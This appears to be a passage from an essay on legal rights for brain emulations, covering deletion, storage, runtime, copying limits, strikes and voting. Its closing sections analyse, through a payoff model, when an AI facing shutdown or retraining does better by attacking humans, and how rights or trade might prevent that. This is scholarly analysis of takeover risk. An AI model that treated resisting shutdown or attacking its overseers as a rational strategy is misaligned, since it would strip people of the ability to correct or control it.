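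OpenMind might plead self-defence, since a badly behaved Emma could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that the early copies were too confused to threaten anybody. The later ones posed no immediate danger, so deleting them was like assassinating innocent scientists for having skills they might misuse. OpenMind had also created the danger itself. Moreover, it could have stored the copies. Self-defence may justify stopping someone, but it hardly justifies erasing her when a pause would make everyone just as safe. Someone who thinks Emma survives as long as any copy does would reject the premise that each deletion destroys a person.

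An owner could comply with a ban on deletion by pausing Ruth and never restarting her. The ban would preserve her chance of a future but wouldn't give her any experience. The law must also require him to keep the archive copy readable, or he could let the disk decay. If he might go bankrupt, it would be safest to deposit the copy with an independent archive.

The duty can't cover every file, though. An emulation who saved her state every five subjective minutes, as Hanson thinks she could afford to, would produce 288 archive copies per subjective day. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, observes that states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people, and that some people defend that status by pointing to what embryos could become. By that reasoning, each of the 288 files would be a person, and deleting them would mean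 killing 288 people. A workable law would protect the newest state of each copy and let the operator overwrite the older ones.

A hearing before termination would let Ruth dispute the facts, such as whether her contract has really expired. If the case takes sixty days, running her at human speed in the meantime costs $6,000, at the invented price of $100 a day. An emulation who works at speed 1,000 would need $6 million to stay at that speed. A judge could instead order a pause until the hearing and have the emulation woken for an afternoon to instruct a lawyer, which would cost about $17. Hearings are harder to justify for spurs, because an hour-long spur costs about $4 to run and a hearing would cost far more. One test case might settle the matter for all copies that started from the same saved state on the same terms.

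Only guaranteed runtime would give an emulated person more life. The futurist George Dvorsky has proposed a right not to be shut down against one's will and supported a right to run in real time. In *Random Rights Are Bad*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticizes both Dvorsky's list of rights and the approach behind it. He compares the approach to a law requiring every meal to come with a waiter, cloth napkins and a window seat, which would close the food trucks and leave only expensive restaurants. A right to real time would make anyone who would otherwise have lived at a thousandth of human speed cost a thousand times as much to run, so fewer such people would exist.

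A reader replied that emulations could waive the rights they didn't want. But Ruth would sign the waiver before the operator copied her, and the copy would be bound by it. If operators preferred people who waived everything, most copies would start with no rights. Hanson's objection is strongest against expensive guarantees, such as running in real time, and much weaker against keeping an archive copy, which may cost a tiny fraction of what running someone costs.

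### When every copy has a claim

Guaranteed runtime runs into a problem that human welfare systems don't have. Suppose there are a million computers, each able to run one person at human speed, and a government promises human speed to every emulation. At first there are only a thousand emulations, so the promise takes up a tenth of one per cent of the hardware. Ruth and 998 others never copy themselves. The remaining one doubles her numbers every day. After *t* days, equal shares would allow each person to run at speed

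1,000,000 / (999 + 2ᵗ)

or at speed 1 if the result is higher than that. On the twentieth day there are 1,049,575 people, and the government can no longer keep its promise. On the thirtieth, each person gets about 1/1,074 of human speed. Ruth has lost more than 99.9 per cent of her runtime, though she has copied nobody, and a single lineage is using nearly all the machines. Building more computers hardly helps. If the stock of hardware doubled every month, the shortage would arrive less than a day later.

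Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a basic income. If digital minds had the same claim to it as humans, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead paid whoever would benefit most, the money would go to those who were cheapest to keep alive, since the sum that supports a human for a day could support a digital mind for a year. They add that a mind that could live for a very long time but faces deletion when young may have an especially strong claim to help. The copies who are easiest to produce in bulk might therefore have the best case for support.

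Shulman and Bostrom see two solutions, which could be combined. A government could favour humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, or it could limit copying. They accept that a similar limit on human births would infringe people's freedom to have children. But they ask us to imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would surely restrict its use, because otherwise anyone could bankrupt the welfare system. If that would be fair to humans, a similar rule for emulations is fair too, because it is based on how fast they can reproduce, not on what they are made of.

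### Four ways to limit the claims

One suggestion is that parents should post a bond large enough to meet the needs of their offspring. For emulations, this would mean an endowment for each new copy. At a return of 3 per cent, a permanent income that pays for human speed takes about $1.2 million, and one that pays for a thousandth of human speed takes about $1,200. Existing people would lose no runtime, because every newcomer would arrive with her own funding. But the larger bond would prevent the creation of some people who could easily support themselves. For example, nobody could create a lawyer who would earn $400 a day and cost $100 a day to run without first finding $1.2 million. A smaller bond would allow more people to be created, but more of them would be left without enough money to keep running if they lost their work. Bonds also favour rich lineages, and they would fall short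 if the price of hardware rose faster than the value of the investments.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that a government could instead issue a fixed number of copying licences. With a million licences for a million machines, everybody who exists runs at full speed, and nobody may create another person until there is a new machine. If a licence becomes free again when its holder ends, anyone who wants a fresh copy of Ruth has a reason to get rid of the old one. Letting the licence expire with the copy, without replacing it, removes this temptation, but then the population shrinks with every accident. Chomanski also fears that people with money or influence would capture any agency that licensed the creation of emulations.

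If the right to runtime belonged to the lineage, each of the thousand lineages in the example would get a thousand machines, however many members it had. On the twentieth day, each member of the lineage that kept doubling would run at about a thousandth of human speed, while Ruth would still have all the runtime she wanted. This would protect existing people from other lineages but not from their own. Ruth's lineage could stop the railway copy to start two new ones, and the railway copy would have no claim against it unless the law let her leave with an equal share of the machines. Somebody would also have to give up machines whenever a new human was scanned, or people scanned later would have no right to runtime.

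A right to storage would be the cheapest protection. At the top of Hanson's range of estimates, storing a person's state costs about a millionth as much as running her at human speed, so one per cent of the budget for a million machines would store ten billion people. People who were still running would lose almost nothing, and operators could go on making copies in huge numbers. After their work, those copies would be stored as files and could only hope that somebody would restart them. Even this right needs some limit, since a lineage that doubled daily would fill the archive on the thirty-fourth day. An operator could delay that by recording only what had changed in each spur since it split off.

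The choice depends on how much weight to give to people who don't exist yet. Bradley and Saad point out that a thief can't compensate his victim by giving a generous present to a stranger. Similarly, an operator who ends Ruth can't make it up to her by starting someone happier on the same machine. This is a good reason to give existing people first claim on hardware already in use, but not to leave spare machines idle. The cheapest mixture is probably to store everyone and require whoever makes a copy to pay a small endowment for running it slowly. The endowment would cost a few dollars in a fast-growing economy, but in a slow-growing one it would be expensive enough to put an end to most spurs.

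### Promises to be terminated

Suppose Ruth agreed that her copy would end after thirty days, but on the thirtieth day the copy no longer wants to end. The operator asks a court to enforce the agreement.

Human law gives him little support. In most countries a victim's consent is no defence to killing. A patient who has signed a consent form can still refuse on the morning of the surgery. English and American courts rarely order people to perform personal services they clearly promised, and award money instead. But a court that saw the copy as software, or saw ending her as the loss of a month's memories, might find none of this relevant.

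The best argument for enforcement is that it lets more people live. If operators can't rely on the thirty-day limit, they will make fewer copies, and some who would happily have kept their word will never get their thirty days. Seeking damages from the copy doesn't solve this, because it has no money, but the court could make the original Ruth pay, since she signed the agreement and kept the house. She would then have a reason to think harder about how her copy would feel on the last day.

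However, the operator wants both his computer back and the copy erased, and a court could order the first and refuse the second. He would get his machine on the agreed day, and the copy's file would go into storage at almost no cost to him. Operators could go on making thirty-day copies at almost the same price as before. A few would have a real reason to want erasure, for instance if the copy had learned a trade secret, but a court could have the file sealed or encrypted. So there is a fairly strong case for enforcing the date but a weak one for enforcing the deletion. Even with a storage order, the copy would not get the future she is asking for unless she or somebody else could pay for it.

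Courts would also need to be careful about what counts as consent. An operator who can restart Ruth from a saved state can ask her the same question as often as he likes. If she agrees to termination only one time in a hundred, because of small differences in how he puts it, then after 300 attempts the chance that he has at least one agreement is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

He can show the court that one and delete the record of the other 299. A rule against restarting anyone who has refused would stop this only if he had to log every attempt where an outsider could see it.

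### The right to stop

A right to continue would be dangerous if Ruth couldn't give it up. A strict ban on deletion would forbid an operator to delete her even if she asked. Since she may live for centuries, and her owner may treat her badly, she has more reason than a human to want a way out. Bradley and Saad think OpenMind's best defence for destroying copies of Emma is that it otherwise treated them so badly that continuing would have been worse for them. Treatment that bad would be wrong, and Emma should be able to escape it by choosing deletion.

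MacAskill and Moorhouse list the option to be turned off among the rights that digital people might have. Because it is so easy to bring someone back from a saved copy, they also suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and a ban on reloading copies that objected to it. Without such a ban, being turned off would mean little for an emulation, because her owner could stop her at her request and put her back to work minutes later from an earlier copy with no memory of having asked.

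The right to stop could become a way of getting rid of people. An owner who may not delete Ruth could make her surroundings so dull or frightening that she asks to be deleted. A court could guard against this by having someone independent move her to decent conditions, run her there for a few days and ask again. It could also start with a pause, which she could arrange in advance to end on a particular date or after a particular event, and allow erasure only after she has confirmed her decision more than once. These safeguards would cost a few hundred dollars, which is little for someone with centuries ahead of her but far too much for a spur, since it runs only briefly.

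In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg worried that some emulations might have rights and yet have lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. BioEdge quotes his concern that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is equally wrong to do so to an emulated one, and that laboratories might end up with many damaged "patients" who needed resources and had no realistic hope of a cure. Unlike a doctor with a suffering human, an operator can pause a damaged emulation for fifty years until someone finds a treatment. Pausing her ends the suffering at once and costs almost nothing, as long as nobody restarts her just to check on her.

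Copies also complicate the right to stop. If the railway copy of Ruth wants to end for good and have all her archives erased, the teaching copy may object, because the files saved before they split are her backups too. A fair rule might give each copy control over her own files saved since the split, and require both to agree before anyone erased an earlier one. The railway copy could then make sure nobody woke her again, but she couldn't prevent the teaching copy from starting another Ruth who had never worked on the railway.

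## Collective pressure, mutual protection and conflict

An emulated person who can't pay for her runtime or get protection from the courts may still have thousands of copies who care what happens to her, and many other emulations may share her worries. Together they could insure one another, strike, vote, or publish the terms on which they are willing to run. They could also break the law, and whether they had reason to would depend largely on what they stood to lose.

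### Insurance within a lineage

Hanson expects copies of one person to trust one another more than human families or identical twins do, and so to share their finances and legal liabilities. They could also insure one another against losing work. Suppose each copy of Ruth, the emulated bridge engineer, has a 5 per cent chance of being out of work in any month, and running her at human speed costs $100 a day (both figures are invented). In an average month, 95 of every 100 copies have jobs, and they can keep the other five running at human speed if each pays $5.26 a day. If the working copies earn only 1 per cent more than their running costs, they can spare just $1 a day each, which would run the other five at about a fifth of that speed.

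In a large lineage the bill is predictable if members lose their jobs independently. With 10,000 members, about 500 are out of work in an average month, and the number rarely goes above 550. But the Ruths all have the same skill, so they tend to lose work together. If *p* is each copy's chance of being out of work, *N* is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' job losses, the standard deviation of the share out of work is

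√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*] )

With 10,000 members, this is about a fifth of a percentage point if ρ is zero and about ten percentage points if ρ is 0.2. In the second case, recruiting another million Ruths would hardly reduce it.

In the worst case, a cheap program learns to check bridge designs and every Ruth loses her job on the same day. Nobody is left to pay premiums, so the lineage must rely on its reserves. If it had put aside $5.26 a day from each member for a year, it could run them all at full speed for nineteen days, or at a thousandth of human speed for about fifty years. A lineage can therefore promise slow running much more credibly than full speed. The Ruths could spread the risk by training some members as lawyers, or by trading insurance with a lineage of lawyers, but neither would help if software took over both trades.

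The lineage would also have to control copying, since otherwise one member could make a thousand unemployed copies and have them all file claims. It would have to decide what to insure as well. Insurance would keep individual copies running only if the members cared about individual copies. Members who see the loss of a copy as being like forgetting a party might pay only to store unlucky members, or might not bother to store them.

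Some members might be tempted not to pay. *Whole brain emulation* points out that a prisoner's dilemma between replicas, only a thought experiment for humans, could really happen to emulations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. In one example, a donation game, Ruth and nineteen copies of her can each keep $5 or give it up so that each of the others gets $1. They end up with $5 each if all keep the money and $19 each if all give it up. Copies who split a minute ago will almost certainly make the same choice, which gives each a reason to donate that strangers lack. That reason is much weaker after a year of separate lives.

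### Refusing to work

A strike succeeds if it costs the employer more than giving in would. The difficulty of finding and training replacements protects human strikers, but an emulation's employer may be able to replace her with an archived copy of herself. Ruth's bargaining power therefore depends on how much she has learned since the newest copy that her employer is able and allowed to start was made.

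If he can restart a copy of Ruth saved last week, he pays $700 to run her while she relearns a week of knowledge, and he loses a week of progress. If his newest copy is a year old, he pays $36,500 and may not be able to shorten the delay much by speeding her up. Hanson notes that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, who would have to speed up too. A spur that split off an hour ago has almost no bargaining power, because he would lose only an hour of knowledge by replacing it.

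The restarted Ruth has the same character and might also refuse to work, but she knows about the dispute only what the employer tells her. The employer could also test a few dozen copies, as the owners in Caplan's scenario do, to find the lowest offer at which most Ruths go back to work. He could then offer the strikers exactly that, and they would be unable to bluff the way human workers can.

A strike by the whole lineage would be stronger. If the lineage keeps all the archive copies, the employer has to hire from another lineage. That may be difficult in a trade where only two or three people are any good, but it should be easy in most trades, since Hanson expects about a thousand lineages to earn most of the wages.

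Emulated strikers do have one advantage over human ones, who have to eat while they hold out. A hundred striking Ruths cost $10,000 a day to run, but the lineage could pause ninety-nine of them and leave one awake to negotiate, for little more than $100 a day. Even if the strike lasted ten years, the paused Ruths wouldn't experience the wait. But the employer could train somebody else in that time, and the paused Ruths would wake up with skills ten years out of date. The plan also fails if the employer owns the computers that hold their files, because he can delete them.

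### Voting

One person, one vote works among humans partly because nobody can produce adult voters quickly. If every running copy could vote, a lineage could have as many votes as it could pay for. Ruth costs about seven cents a minute to run. If a city had a million other voters and casting a vote took a minute, her lineage could outvote them all for about $70,000, provided it could rent enough machines. Hanson noted in 1994 that copying might force substantial changes to the rule, though he added that a large lineage would at least find it easy to choose a representative.

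In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. If a lineage spends *B* a day on running its members, and running one at human speed costs *c* a day, its total voting weight is

*B* / *c*

however it divides the money. For $1,000 a day, it can run ten Ruths at human speed, one at ten times human speed, or ten thousand at a thousandth of human speed, and each arrangement gives it a weight of ten. Making copies therefore gains it nothing. Hanson thinks the system is feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. Officials would need to know everyone's average speed over a long period, or lineages would save up and run very fast on election day.

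Speed-weighted voting gives power to whoever can pay for runtime. A spur retired at a thousandth of human speed gets a thousandth of a vote, and a paused person gets none. Yet these people depend most on laws about archives and trusts, because they can't look after their own affairs.

*3. Uploading* proposes counting original biological people instead. Each has one vote, shared by a lineage made up of all their copies and the human original, if the scan left her alive. This also removes the incentive to make copies for extra votes, and lets slow and paused people keep a share if their lineage allows it. But a thousand lineages among eight billion humans would have only about one vote in eight million, even if they had a trillion members. Emulated people would then need humans to vote for their protection.

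Some humans would have reasons to do so. Anyone who hopes to be scanned has an interest in good rules about deletion and storage, much as young workers do in pensions. Other humans would have an emulated parent or spouse. Ruth's sister would presumably vote against letting anyone delete Ruth, but she might care much less about the ten-thousandth copy. An engineer who had lost his job to those copies might vote the other way. Hanson expected a strong political reaction against wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values.

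He thought most humans would get richer, even as their own wages fell, if most of them owned shares in firms that lent to emulations and a large enough part of emulated wages went to repaying the loans. They would then have a reason to oppose a ban on emulations. But a creditor's support for Ruth is more limited than a sister's, because a creditor benefits from her continued running only while she might still repay the loan.

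Elections may also come too slowly. Someone who runs at a thousand times human speed lives through a thousand subjective years between annual votes. Politics within emulated cities could move faster, but Hanson expects shifting coalitions of lineages to dominate it, so people might lose their protections as soon as the coalition changed.

### Publishing terms in advance

Members of a lineage could also announce in advance how they will respond to good and bad treatment. The fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, set in 2040, is about a man called LoadBear who died in 2028 and whose preserved brain was scanned in 2037. His copies have published the file they all started from and invite anyone to run it on certain terms.

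A new LoadBear owes his owner the cost of running him, but the debt must be reasonable, and he must go free if he has no fair chance of paying it off. The owner may run him slowly but may not torture him, and must let him talk freely to at least one outside body, such as the government of Canada. An owner who no longer wants him should pause him and store the file, or give it to someone who will. Resetting him to an earlier state is considered nearly the same as killing him and requires his consent.

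LoadBear explains why both sides would keep to this. A copy who works willingly gives his owner a reason to keep running him, and his good record encourages other people to start more copies. The owner gets a worker who can keep part of what he earns and so tries harder than one who hopes only to avoid punishment. If the owner breaks the terms, the copy considers himself free and looks for somewhere else to run.

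The terms work like a strike threat that a lineage makes once on behalf of every future copy. Unlike a strike, they can protect a new copy that has not yet learned anything its owner would miss. The terms fail if the owner can hide what he does. The published file contains LoadBear's memories only up to his death, so each new copy learns about the terms from a start-up script, which a dishonest owner could leave out. In the story, 2,387 LoadBears are running and another 182, about 7 per cent of the known copies, have stopped reporting, and nobody can count the copies that owners started in secret.

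LoadBear can tolerate these losses because he mainly wants at least one copy of himself to survive indefinitely, and there are about 15,000 stored files. The arrangement would suit Ruth poorly if she cared about her current copy or feared mind theft. It also rules out full mutual insurance, because the LoadBears can't control who starts a new copy and so refuse to take on one another's debts. And it might fail commercially, since a customer can choose a lineage that works as well and asks for less.

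### Conflict or trade

If Ruth's owner can delete her as soon as she strikes or complains, she may have little to lose by resisting unlawfully. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to analyse a similar situation, involving AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law such a system is property, and its owner has good reason to replace it with one that serves him better.

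Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
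| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. So the AI does better by attacking either way, and so do the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides end up with 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

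Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough to prevent conflict. Suppose the law lets humans exploit the AI but obliges them to treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, which leaves 3,500 for them. The AI then gains more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the humans still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which is worth 3,000 to them. But this works only if exploitation yields enough for both sides. If attacking a passive opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. The AI may also doubt that humans will keep respecting a right that costs them money.

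Property and enforceable contracts are different because they let both sides gain from trade. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each party, and they can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each party has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today.

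The calculation depends on how long each side expects to go on trading. If trade has a chance *x* of ending for good after each exchange, the expected gain is 3/*x*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *x* is below 0.06 per cent. With one exchange a day, this threshold is equivalent to a risk of about 20 per cent a year that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but above that level of risk no number of exchanges is enough. The threshold is only illustrative because the payoffs are. Still, the calculation suggests that a right to trade does little to keep the peace with someone who expects to be gone soon.

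Even when trade is worth more than conflict, each side has to trust the other. A party that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If long-run trade is worth *V* to each side, trading is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will also trade is greater than

1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

A chance of 17 per cent is enough if *V* is 10,000, but it has to be 91 per cent if *V* is 5,100. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would also help here, because it would show that humans intended to cooperate.

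### How far the game applies to emulations

Ruth, too, has more reason to obey the law if she has savings and an enforceable contract, because she could lose both by breaking it. She gains little by obeying it if her owner can end her at will and take whatever she earns.

But her goals would differ from those of the AI in the model. She loves her sister and would hate to live in a world where humans had lost everything, so a successful attack would be worth much less to her than 5,000, which makes peace easier. The model also treats all AIs as a single player because copies with identical goals might well act as one. Newly split Ruths might do so, but Ruths who have lived apart for years are less likely to, and different lineages compete with one another. Ruth's quarrel may also be with one owner, who could himself be an emulation, rather than with humanity.

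Her attitude to copies has a less predictable effect. If she cares only about her lineage and has an archive copy safely stored elsewhere, she has less need to fight for her current copy, but she also risks less by fighting. A self-concerned spur due to end in an hour has almost nothing of her own to lose, however much property her lineage has. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests a workable rule of holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does, with insurance to cover the fines. The spur's lineage would then have a reason to treat her well or to be careful about copying her, but the rule would restrain the spur only if she cared about the other copies.

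Trade also requires emulations to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that humans will have nothing to offer AI, and they answer it with comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI that was better than Ruth at everything might still hire her, but it might pay her less than the $100 a day she needs to keep running. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if AI is short of something that humans need to survive, such as energy. Emulations are especially exposed to this problem because they run on computers, which AI systems also need.

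Avoiding war can also leave the weaker side with very little. In another of their examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so each prefers any division that gives it more. If emulations had only a 5 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 4 per cent to them, and they would have reason to accept any settlement that gave them slightly more, even if it didn't pay for everyone's runtime.

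### Whether integration would prevent revolt

Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations were unlikely to revolt if they were part of ordinary society. People don't worry much that their children will seize power and refuse to repay their student loans, or that short people will kill all the tall people. Many groups could take over if they coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they might reasonably fear that blond people would be killed next and that nobody would then be safe. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled. Hanson therefore wanted emulations to live and work among humans and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought it might be especially unwise to treat them as property.

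The comparison with short people is weaker than it looks, because a million copies of one person, who know and trust one another, could coordinate much more easily than people who have little in common except their height. Integration would also be harder under Hanson's later forecast, which puts most emulations in a few dense cities, typically running at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, an hour's conversation with a human would last about six weeks for an emulation. He expects their poverty to make war more likely, though he thinks their subjective age would make them more peaceful. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* adds that living in a few huge cities would make them extremely vulnerable in a war. That would give them a strong reason to keep the peace, but it could also tempt either side to attack first if it thought war was coming.

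Friendly relations and good laws may not be enough if computers are insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise international politics. The risk therefore depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. The case for peace through trade assumes that owners can protect their computers, since legal title to a computer gives Ruth something to lose only if she can keep it.

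Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson likewise argued that delay would make the change more sudden. Computers have improved a great deal since he wrote, but if early emulations are as expensive to run as the 2026 memo on emulation and AI estimated, their number would probably grow slowly at first, giving people some time to improve security and pass laws.

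### Whether rights would make conflict worse

Property and contract rights would let emulations grow rich, and they could spend the money on weapons or political influence. A government that granted these rights might therefore lose its ability to control the emulations.

Salib and Goldstein consider this objection for AI. They reply that rights make little difference to a system too weak to threaten anybody, or to one so strong that it has nothing to fear from humans or gain by trading with them. For systems in between, conflict is almost certain in their model without rights, so granting rights can hardly make it more likely. Rights could still make an eventual conflict worse if an AI used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer needed peace. They would try to prevent this by attaching duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve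 their own abilities without human oversight, and could fine violators or restrict their business.

The reply is weaker for emulations because conflict is less certain if they are denied rights. People have often submitted to owners and tyrants for generations without a general revolt, and employers may choose emulations for their docility. If emulations without rights were unlikely to rebel, granting them rights could raise the danger by giving them more resources. That would be a reason to fear granting rights, though hardly a moral justification for withholding them.

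The proposed safeguards would also remove some of emulations' other protections. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, since copies could soon outnumber humans and might coordinate easily. A limit on copying could benefit emulations already running by helping to keep their wages up. But Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs comprehensive privacy rights, so that humans could judge how powerful the AIs were, and would forbid them to invest in political influence. Under the same rules, Ruth would find it harder to hide an archive copy from thieves or to campaign for a law against deleting her.
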